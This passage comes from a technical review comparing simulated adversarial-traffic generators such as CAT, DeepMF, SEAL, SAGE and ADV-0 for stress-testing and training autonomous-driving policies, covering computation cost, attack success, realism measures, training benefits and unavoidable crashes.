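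STRIVE's running time varies 64-fold across these four papers. Differences in hardware, the number of vehicles, the planner and the number of rounds could all contribute, as could leaving out the final check for an escape route. Times from different papers therefore can't be compared directly. Comparisons within each paper are more reliable, and STRIVE is the slowest method in all four.

Other methods that refine an attack through repeated trials are also slow. In Li and colleagues' tests against the replay planner, three of them took 44 to 65 seconds per scene. A random search over the adversary's accelerations took 1.55 seconds but produced far fewer collisions.

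The guided diffusion model from 2025 takes nearly three minutes per scene, about half the time of AdvSim, an older method that optimizes the adversary's accelerations. Adv-BMT is much faster because it starts from a collision instead of searching for one. It places a vehicle in contact with the ego vehicle and uses a neural network to work backwards in half-second steps to the start of the scene. It then rejects trajectories that turn too sharply or barely move, which wastes some computation. Liu and colleagues used only Adv-BMT and CAT to generate attacks during training because the other methods were too slow. SEAL took 2.36 seconds per scene in their tests.

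### Replanning and live use

Against the replay planner, DeepMF took 1.39 seconds per scene when it planned all eight seconds in one search. Replanning every four seconds took 1.69 seconds, every two seconds 2.29 seconds, and every second 3.58 seconds. These versions run one, two, four and eight searches per scene, so each extra search adds about 0.3 seconds. Each scene also appears to take a fixed 1.1 seconds, perhaps for loading the recording and choosing the adversary. The times against the IDM planner were almost the same.

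The search is fast enough to run live in a simulator. The version that replans every second needs 3.58 seconds of computation for eight seconds of driving, and each search takes less than a third of the time until the next one. A simulator can also pause while the search runs, so a slow search reduces the number of scenes per hour but doesn't affect the result.

A real car on a test track can't pause during a search. In 0.3 seconds, a car at 30 miles an hour travels 4 meters, so the adversary would act on slightly outdated positions. If an autonomous vehicle used the same calculation to predict reactions to its own plans, and updated its plan ten times a second, it would need to finish each search and all its other computation in under 0.1 seconds. The published times are averages, so some searches take longer, but a vehicle in traffic has to meet its deadline every time.

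### Ways to cut the cost

The simplest way to reduce computation is to use fewer candidates. Going from 32 to 6 would cut the conditional design from 33 forecasts to 7. It would reduce CAT's computation very little, because CAT needs one forecast either way and its overlap checks are fast. The discarded candidates would mostly be the improbable maneuvers that a well-trained policy is most likely to fail against.

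A search can also skip some candidates without changing the result. A candidate's score is its probability multiplied by the predicted chance of a collision, so the score can never exceed that probability. The program can therefore score candidates from most to least probable and stop once the next probability is lower than the best score so far. In the lane-change example, the hard cut-in scored 0.09, so any remaining candidate with a probability below 0.09 could be ignored. The pseudocode for CAT and DeepMF doesn't use this shortcut and scores every candidate. The shortcut would save DeepMF the most time, but it would save none in scenes where no candidate collides, because the best score stays at zero.

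Computing all 32 conditional forecasts as a batch on a graphics card takes less time than computing them one at a time, but it uses more memory and the same amount of arithmetic. DeepMF's network takes the adversary's path as part of its input, so it has to process the map and traffic again for each candidate, which limits the savings. A network that added the path at a later stage could process the scene once and reuse the result, but it couldn't use the path to determine which parts of the scene matter.

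Checking for overlaps less often saves little computation and risks missing crashes. Sampling two trajectories every half second instead of every tenth of a second cuts the number of checks to a fifth. But at 30 miles an hour a car moves 6.7 meters in half a second, more than its own length, so a crossing car could pass through the autonomous vehicle's path between checks. At ten checks a second, it moves only 1.3 meters between checks.

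Replacing simulation with an estimate saves the most computation. SEAL's neural network predicts the result of each candidate from a stored drive, so scoring 32 candidates against five drives takes 160 predictions and no new simulation. To limit the computation needed for the simulations that trained the network, Stoler and colleagues had the IDM driver control every vehicle, so each simulation provided examples from several vehicles. SEAL still runs five rounds of attack and simulation in sequence to generate a test scene, and uses the last one. At MetaDrive's top speed, the simulations in these five rounds alone take 1.3 seconds.

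ADV-0's geometric estimate also avoids simulating the candidates. The work is proportional to the number of scenes × 32 × 5 × T, and the program does it all in one batch. On the same two graphics cards as the CAT run, training for a million steps took 4.5 hours with this estimate and 5.9 hours when ADV-0 also retrained its generator. Memory use was 23.4 gigabytes, compared with 18.9 for CAT. Simulating all 32 candidates for 12,500 drives would have added about 30 hours on one PC.

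Using the estimate sometimes leads to the wrong candidate, but the other shortcuts did worse. On average, the ego vehicle's reward was 2.3 points higher with the candidates chosen this way than with the most harmful ones. The gap was 3.4 points for a trained network and 4.4 for looking up the results of similar past drives.

A tester with a finished driving system could use the estimate to shortlist candidates and then simulate only those. Simulating four candidates takes about 1.1 seconds, compared with 8.5 seconds for all 32, and still includes the tested system's real reaction. However, the worst candidate falls outside the estimate's top four in about one scene in six.

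### Several adversaries

The number of trajectory combinations grows exponentially with the number of adversaries. If each adversary has 32 candidate trajectories, two have 1,024 combinations and three have 32,768. The table shows how this affects the two designs.

| Adversaries | Combinations | Conditional forecasts needed | Overlap checks with five stored drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 | 12,800 |
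| 2 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 107,520 |
| 3 | 32,768 | 32,768 | 284,160 |

Stored drives of the autonomous vehicle scale well to multiple adversaries because they don't change with the adversaries' trajectories. The program can check each adversary's candidate trajectories against the stored drives separately, then check the adversaries' candidates against each other to rule out combinations in which the adversaries collide. It then only needs to look up these results to score a combination.

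With several adversaries, a conditional predictor needs a new forecast for every combination of their candidate trajectories, because the ego vehicle may respond differently when two cars approach it at once. If DeepMF used 32 candidates per adversary and its conditional forecasts took up most of the 0.3 seconds per search with one adversary, a search would take about 10 seconds with two adversaries and over five minutes with three.

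Planning the attackers one after another, as Challenger does, would reduce the number of conditional forecasts to 64 for two adversaries and 96 for three. But it fixes the first attacker's trajectory before planning the second, so it can miss attacks that work only in combination, such as one car blocking the ego vehicle's escape lane while another brakes in front of it. The blocking car poses no threat alone, so nothing would favor that trajectory if the car were planned first.

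STRIVE adjusts all vehicles' trajectories together, so it doesn't have to list combinations of them. Its computation grows with the number of vehicles because its decoder passes information between every pair at each time step. The number of pairs, 45 for ten vehicles and 190 for twenty, grows far more slowly than the number of combinations.

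## Measured attacks, realism and effect on training

Zhang and colleagues tested CAT's attacks on 100 Waymo scenes. They ran each scene with three ego drivers that did not learn during the test: the replay planner, the IDM planner, and a policy they had already trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the ego vehicle crashed.

| Attack | Replay planner | IDM planner | Trained policy |
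|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered scenes) | 0 | 34 | 14 |
| M2I, adapted for attacks | 47 | 41 | 19 |
| STRIVE | 85 | 82 | 66 |
| CAT, one stored drive | 91 | 71 | 62 |
| CAT, five stored drives | 91 | 86 | 69 |

The IDM planner crashed in 34 of the unaltered scenes, while the original human drivers crashed in none. The surrounding cars repeat their recorded motion, so if the planner drives more slowly than the person it replaced, the car behind may run into it. Compared with this baseline, M2I raised the IDM planner's crash rate by only 7 points, while CAT with five stored drives raised it by 52.

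The difference between CAT and STRIVE is less clear. With five stored drives, CAT led STRIVE by 4 points against the IDM planner and by 3 against the trained policy, but with one stored drive it trailed by 11 and 4. On 100 scenes, chance alone can shift a rate near 70% by four or five points. CAT's clear advantage is that it takes seconds, while STRIVE takes minutes.

Li and colleagues ran DeepMF on 1,500 Waymo scenes. When DeepMF replanned every second, the adversarial vehicle hit the ego vehicle in 93% of scenes with the replay planner and 88% with the IDM planner. With a single plan for all eight seconds, the rates were 88% and 84%. Replanning helps even against the replay planner, which never reacts, probably because each new search starts from the ego vehicle's true position and corrects the earlier forecast.

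Replanned attacks cause more collisions, but at lower speeds. Against the replay planner, replanning reduced the average relative speed at impact from 5.70 to 4.22 meters per second, or about 45% less kinetic energy. A tester who cares about severe crashes might prefer an attack planned only once.

The DeepMF paper compares DeepMF with STRIVE, with a method called ART that disturbs normal trajectories, and with three black-box searches over the adversary's steering and acceleration. DeepMF had the highest collision rate against both planners. The tables don't include CAT, although the DeepMF paper calls it "our previous work."

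Both papers include STRIVE, so DeepMF and CAT can be roughly compared. DeepMF, replanning every second, beat STRIVE by 7 points against the replay planner and 10 against the IDM planner. CAT with five stored drives beat it by 6 points against the replay planner and 4 against the IDM planner. DeepMF may therefore be somewhat stronger against the IDM planner, but the scenes differ, and Li and colleagues don't report how often that planner crashes without an attack.

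Tests against the replay planner can't show whether a driver would escape an attack. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports tests of ADV-0 in which even a crude attack that follows hand-written rules hit the replay planner in every scene. The table gives the crash rates from those tests, in percent.

| Attack | Replay planner | IDM planner | Trained policy |
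|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19 | 17 |
| Hand-written rules | 100 | 75 | 70 |
| CAT | 90 | 43 | 37 |
| SEAL | 59 | 37 | 38 |
| SAGE | 75 | 37 | 35 |
| ADV-0 | 91 | 46 | 41 |

ADV-0 did slightly better than CAT against every driver. SEAL was far weaker than CAT against the replay planner but equally strong against the trained policy, so ranking the attacks by their results against the replay planner would be misleading.

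CAT's attack success rate against a trained policy was 62% in its original test and 37% here. The two tests used different policies, scenes and attack settings, and an attack success rate applies to a particular pairing of attacker and driver. Rates from different papers are comparable only when both papers include the same driver and the same unaltered scenes.

### How realistic the attacks are

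The hand-written rules had the highest success rates by a wide margin, so success rate alone gives no reason to use a trajectory predictor. The predictor is meant to keep the adversary's driving plausible, and its benefit should be judged by measures of realism.

Li and colleagues use four such measures, two for acceleration and two for the path. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* compares how often each acceleration a occurs in human driving, P(a), and in the generated driving, Q(a):

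KL = Σ_a P(a) · log [ P(a) / Q(a) ]

It is zero when the two distributions match. The *Wasserstein distance* is the average amount by which the accelerations in one set would have to change to match the other. The *symmetric segment-path distance* measures how far the points of one path lie from the nearest part of the other, averaged in both directions. The *Hausdorff distance* is the largest such gap. Lower is better for all four. The table gives the results against the replay planner.

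| Method | KL divergence | Wasserstein | Segment-path | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMF, replanning every second | 1.14 | 1.02 | 1.27 | 11.93 |
| Genetic search | 2.26 | 2.92 | 2.51 | 13.99 |
| Bayesian search | 1.19 | 3.06 | 2.64 | 15.09 |
| Random search | 1.32 | 4.32 | 4.47 | 20.02 |
| ART | 11.73 | 15.27 | 23.61 | 38.64 |
| STRIVE | 8.79 | 8.77 | 6.13 | 94.85 |

DeepMF also scored best on all four measures against the IDM planner. Replanning helped here too, cutting the Wasserstein distance from 1.97 to 1.02 against the replay planner. The margins vary a great deal. The Bayesian search almost matches DeepMF on KL divergence but is three times worse on Wasserstein distance, so reporting only one of the two could give quite a different impression.

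The acceleration measures ignore the order and circumstances of maneuvers, so a driver who brakes hard for a red light and one who brakes equally hard in front of a following car contribute the same values. The path measures ignore time. If the left-hand car in the two-lane example stopped for two seconds and then accelerated to catch up, its path would still match the recording exactly.

Similarity to the recording is also an odd target for an attack, because the recorded drive would score perfectly without endangering anyone. These measures therefore favor the smallest change that still causes a crash, and they penalize an ordinary left turn if the recorded driver went straight.

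*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) adds penalties for implausible behavior, motion a car could hardly perform, hitting other objects, and crossing forbidden lines on the map. Its system, SAGE, lets a tester choose how much realism to give up for danger.

SAGE tunes a pretrained motion predictor on pairs of trajectories, as ADV-0 does. Any trajectory that obeys the map ranks above any that breaks it. Among those that obey it, the ranking depends on a weighted score that rewards danger and penalizes implausible driving. Nie and colleagues tune two copies of the network, one weighted toward danger and one toward realism, and then average the parameters inside them:

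θ(λ) = (1 − λ) · θ_real + λ · θ_adv

The tester sets λ for each scene without further training. The blend works because both copies started from the same network and stayed fairly close to it, so behavior changes smoothly between them. The success rate against the replay planner was 16% with a weight on danger of 0, 50% with a weight of 0.5, and 76% with a weight of 1.

At the most aggressive setting, SAGE and CAT compare as follows against the replay planner. Lower is better in every row except the first.

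| Measure | CAT | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 95% | 76% |
| Implausible behavior | 8.94 | 1.43 |
| Impossible motion | 3.14 | 2.48 |
| Crossing forbidden lines | 9.08 | 1.08 |
| Acceleration, distance from human driving | 1.56 | 2.10 |

CAT looks more human than SAGE on the last measure, which resembles one of DeepMF's, but much worse on the penalties. A car can accelerate and brake normally while crossing a solid line, so the acceleration figures don't measure such violations. Nie and colleagues trained SAGE to avoid them, so its penalties are low partly because it was tested on its own objective, but the gap in line crossings is still more than eightfold.

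SAGE's attacks were more realistic than CAT's and hit a trained policy that reacts almost as often, in 28% of scenes compared with 30%. The hand-written rules hit it in 66% of scenes, but their penalty for impossible motion was about 114, compared with 3 for CAT.

### What training on the attacks achieves

To test whether training on the attacks makes a driving policy safer, Zhang and colleagues trained policies from scratch on 400 scenes and tested them on the other 100. They compared training on unaltered recordings, on attacks that follow hand-written rules, on attacks planned once in advance against the logged ego path, and with CAT, which plans new attacks against the current policy. The table gives the results in percent.

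| Training | Crashes, unaltered scenes | Crashes, attacked scenes | Route completed, attacked scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered recordings | 19.89 | 43.33 | 63.48 |
| Hand-written rules | 15.61 | 30.31 | 56.68 |
| Attacks fixed in advance | 17.15 | 36.96 | 63.48 |
| CAT | 13.43 | 28.15 | 67.62 |

CAT reduced crashes by about a third in both tests. The comparison with attacks fixed in advance is the most informative because it isolates the benefit of continually updating them, which was 3.7 points on unaltered scenes and 8.8 on attacked ones. The rules came within about 2 points of CAT in both crash columns, but the resulting policy covered much less of its route and seems to have learned mostly to hold back. The route completion figures in the first and third rows are identical, including the spread between runs, so one of them is probably a copying error.

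The second test is less independent than the first because Zhang and colleagues generated its dangerous scenes with CAT, so the CAT-trained policy had already encountered that kind of attack in training. Stoler and colleagues criticize this practice across the field. They also test their own policies on scenes from other generators and on unaltered recorded scenes that an earlier method had identified as dangerous. They report that policies trained with SEAL had task success rates more than 20% higher than policies trained with previous methods, including on the recorded dangerous scenes.

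Nie and colleagues measured how much a policy benefits from being tested on the kind of attack it was trained on. They trained policies in four ways and tested each on attacks from three sources. The table gives the crash rates in percent.

| Training | SAGE's attacks | CAT's attacks | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 31 | 31 | 33 |
| CAT | 37 | 30 | 39 |
| Hand-written rules | 33 | 35 | 29 |
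| Unaltered recordings | 44 | 45 | 46 |

Every attack-trained policy did best, or tied for best, on the attacks it had trained on. The CAT-trained policy crashed in 30% of CAT's scenes but 39% of the rule-based ones. The SAGE-trained policy performed more evenly across attacks and covered the most route in all three tests. Nie and colleagues credit its training schedule, which gradually made the attacks more aggressive and more frequent. On CAT's attacks, the SAGE-trained and CAT-trained policies differed by one point, well within the spread between runs.

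ADV-0 has the broadest comparison so far. It uses six reinforcement learning algorithms with five random seeds each, so every figure below is an average over 30 policies. It tests each policy on unaltered scenes and on four kinds of attack.

| Training | Unaltered scenes | ADV-0's attacks | CAT's attacks | SAGE's attacks | Hand-written rules | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 15.9 | 28.9 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 24.0 |
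| CAT | 18.3 | 33.2 | 31.3 | 30.7 | 26.1 | 27.9 |
| Hand-written rules | 20.1 | 33.1 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 27.9 | 28.7 |
| Unaltered recordings | 20.9 | 37.4 | 36.8 | 33.9 | 31.0 | 32.0 |

Policies trained with ADV-0 crashed least in every column, even against CAT's attacks, which the CAT policies had trained on. They also covered more of the route, 71% on average compared with 68% for CAT. The table includes SAGE's attacks but no policies trained with SAGE, so it can't be used to compare ADV-0 and SAGE as training methods.

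On unaltered scenes, CAT lowered the crash rate by 2.6 percentage points here, compared with 6.5 in its own paper. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison and reported a drop of 2.7 points. But SAGE, ADV-0 and this 2026 paper come from overlapping groups at Tongji University and the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, share many design choices, and use CAT as the baseline to outperform. A test by an unrelated group would carry more weight.

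ADV-0's test on dangerous and unusual recorded scenes gave a similar ranking. When surrounding traffic reacted, the shortest time to collision averaged 0.99 seconds for policies trained with ADV-0, 0.83 for those trained with CAT and 0.59 for those trained on unaltered recordings. A larger value means a wider safety margin. Since people drove these scenes, they provide better evidence than attacks from any generator.

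Adversarial training can also improve planners that first learned from recordings of human driving. After this fine-tuning, PlanTF's crash rate fell from 35.7% to 26.3% and SMART's from 39.6% to 30.5%.

Yet all of these policies drive poorly. The best group in the six-algorithm comparison still crashed in 16% of scenes that a person had driven without incident. Some of those crashes may happen because the other traffic doesn't react, but a policy this weak has a lot of room to improve. It is an open question how much a capable driving system would gain from the same training.

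### Crashes that nobody could avoid

In the two-lane example, the left-hand car is half a length ahead, so its rear bumper is about 2.4 meters behind the ego vehicle's front bumper. The ego vehicle has to fall back that far to let the car in, which takes nearly 0.8 seconds when braking at 8 m/s², close to the limit on dry asphalt. If the left-hand car closes the sideways gap in half a second, even a driver with no reaction time can't avoid the collision by braking. If there is also a barrier on the right, swerving won't work either.

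Such a crash counts as a success for the attacker, but it does not measure the ego driver's quality, because even a perfect driver would have crashed. It is also not useful for training, because reinforcement learning compares the results of different actions, and here every action has the same result. Mei, Nie and colleagues add that a policy punished whatever it does may learn not to drive at all. The low route completion after rule-based training fits that explanation, although very aggressive but avoidable attacks could also make a policy too cautious.

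Mei and colleagues define a scene as solvable if at least one driver could get through it safely. Since they can't test every possible driver, they use one expert, a program that knows exactly where every other vehicle will go. The expert brakes when it predicts a collision from the front or side, and speeds up if a car is closing in from behind and the road ahead is clear. For each of DenseTNT's 32 candidate trajectories, they simulate the scene with the expert driving the ego vehicle. They count the candidate as solvable if the expert doesn't crash and completes at least 85% of the route.

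DenseTNT is then tuned on pairs consisting of a solvable candidate and an unsolvable one. If the expert fails against all 32 candidates, the one that lets it get farther is preferred. The number of unsolvable candidates fell from 606 to 20, and the share of solvable ones rose from 96.05% to 99.87%. The average shortest time to collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds, so the generator did not just become harmless.

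These counts match 32 candidates in each of the study's 480 scenes, or 15,360 trajectories. Only 4% were unsolvable to begin with, but that averages more than one per scene. A search for collisions is likely to pick them, so they probably make up well over 4% of the attacks CAT would choose. The total also seems to include scenes on which Mei and colleagues tuned the generator, so the improvement on new scenes may be smaller.

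The expert can misjudge whether a scene is solvable. It follows its lane and has no rule for swerving around another car, so it may fail in scenes that a skilled driver would survive. It also receives the adversary's trajectory in advance and can brake before the cut-in begins, so a scene can count as solvable even if a driver who had to see the danger first would always crash. The same advance information makes conditional forecasts misleading.

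Mei and colleagues then trained driving policies on the tuned generator's attacks, in a system called AlignADV. The table compares crash rates in percent and the number of training steps each method needed to bring its crash rate on unaltered scenes below 16%.

| Training | Unaltered scenes | Attacked scenes | Steps to reach 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered recordings | 18.65 | 40.31 | Not reached |
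| CAT | 15.95 | 35.77 | 950,002 |
| Solvable attacks | 14.79 | 33.27 | 692,842 |
| Solvable attacks, scenes chosen by predicted failure | 11.80 | 31.37 | 564,274 |

Making the attacks solvable lowered the crash rate by 1.2 points on unaltered scenes, which is less than the spread between runs, and by 2.5 points on attacked ones. The larger gain on unaltered scenes came from choosing which scenes to train on more often. In the last row, a second network predicts how likely the current policy is to get through each scene, and training draws more often on scenes where the predicted chance is low. Policies failed in 88.5% of the cases where the network predicted failure with the highest confidence.

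The paper's headline result is that its method takes 40.6% fewer training steps than CAT to reach a 16% crash rate. That threshold is just above CAT's final crash rate, so CAT reaches it only at the end of training. A different threshold might give a much smaller reduction.

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RiskStage*, check for an escape while the attack is still under construction. Their system inserts a new vehicle into a recorded scene and searches for a dangerous trajectory for it. For each candidate, it tries a family of responses by the ego vehicle that combine changes of speed with shifts to the side. A response counts as an escape if the ego vehicle stays on the road, avoids the adversary and all other traffic, and moves in a way that a car physically can. The search minimizes a score that contains the term

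s = (1 − c) · (1 + d) + γ · c · (1 − f)

Here c is 1 if the adversary would hit the ego vehicle on its recorded path and 0 otherwise, d is the scaled smallest distance between the two, and f is 1 if the system finds an escape. A candidate that misses gets a penalty that grows with the distance, and one that hits but leaves no escape gets the penalty γ. The term is zero only for a collision with an escape, and the system keeps only those scenes.

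Xie and colleagues tested whether including the full scene in the search makes the collisions it finds easier to avoid, using 50 scenes with three attempts each. When the search considered only the adversary and ignored road edges and other traffic, it found 107 collisions, 15% of them unavoidable. With the full scene included, it found 105, only 1% of them unavoidable, so the number of avoidable collisions rose from 91 to 104. CAT's search also ignores the rest of the traffic, so some of its collisions may be unavoidable too.

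RiskStage can wrongly reject a scene if the escape lies outside the set of responses it tests. It also assumes that other traffic follows its recorded motion, so a car behind will not slow down when the ego vehicle brakes. A response may begin as soon as the adversary starts moving, which can be before a driver would have reason to react. STRIVE's check for an escape route similarly depends on what its search can find.

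CAT, DeepMF and ADV-0 report attack success rates that include crashes the autonomous vehicle could not have avoided. The share of useful attacks is therefore lower than those rates, by an amount that nobody has measured for CAT or DeepMF.

### Systems that drive from camera images

The drivers in most of these tests receive a simplified description of the traffic. Zhang and colleagues' policy, for example, detects vehicles and road edges with a simulated laser scanner. A complete driving system also has to recognize the danger in its camera images.

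Geng and colleagues attacked two such systems, UniAD and VAD, on more than 500 Waymo segments. MetaDrive simulates the traffic, an image generator turns each moment into realistic camera views, and the tested model plans its path from those views. The attack uses the variant of CAT's score that adds a penalty for jerky motion.

| Model | Attack | Collision-avoidance score | Route completed | Segments finished |
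|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | No | 0.892 | 90.5% | 86.7% |
| UniAD | Yes | 0.550 | 67.9% | 39.8% |
| VAD | No | 0.854 | 84.8% | 80.6% |
| VAD | Yes | 0.574 | 64.8% | 40.8% |

Under attack, both models finished about half as many segments as they did without one. Geng and colleagues attribute the failures to the adversary and not to the images, and the runs without an attack support this because they use the same image generator. But the generated images do make detection harder. UniAD scored 37.9 for detecting objects on real photographs and 18.5 on generated ones. Poorer detection may be good enough for calm traffic but still cause a model to detect a cut-in too late.

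The models also update only twice a second in the simulation, which leaves little chance to escape a sudden maneuver. Geng and colleagues don't check whether escape was possible. The test shows that these models handle attacks badly, but it probably overstates how badly they would do with real cameras and faster updates.

Xie and colleagues tested UniAD, VAD and DiffusionDrive with scenes from RiskStage. They reconstructed each recorded scene in 3D from its photographs, added the adversary and rendered new views from all six cameras. In their main test, each model planned three seconds ahead from the car's recorded position, but the car never followed the plan. The plans would have led to a collision in 19% to 21% of cases on the test set with attacks, compared with about 2% on the original scenes.

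Fine-tuning on RiskStage's scenes reduced collisions by 9% to 12% in relative terms, but only by about two percentage points. Xie and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning on rendered images without an adversary, so the gain doesn't come only from adapting to rendered images.

The models also drove in ten simulated scenarios where the car does follow the plan. UniAD's overall driving score rose from 0.331 to 0.413 when a quarter of its training scenes contained an attack. All three models drove best when 25% or 50% of the scenes contained one, although they had the fewest collisions in the planning test at 100%. Ten scenarios are too few to determine the best proportion, but training only on scenes with attacks seems to make overall driving worse than training on a mix.

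None of these studies used a physical car. In this literature, a "real-world scenario" usually means a recording replayed in a simulator. Zhang and colleagues argue that their use of recorded scenes makes transfer to real driving promising, but they report no road or track test. ADV-0 lists its dependence on a detailed simulator as a limitation and describes the extension to camera input as likely to be difficult. No published figure yet links a lower crash rate under these attacks to fewer crashes on the road.
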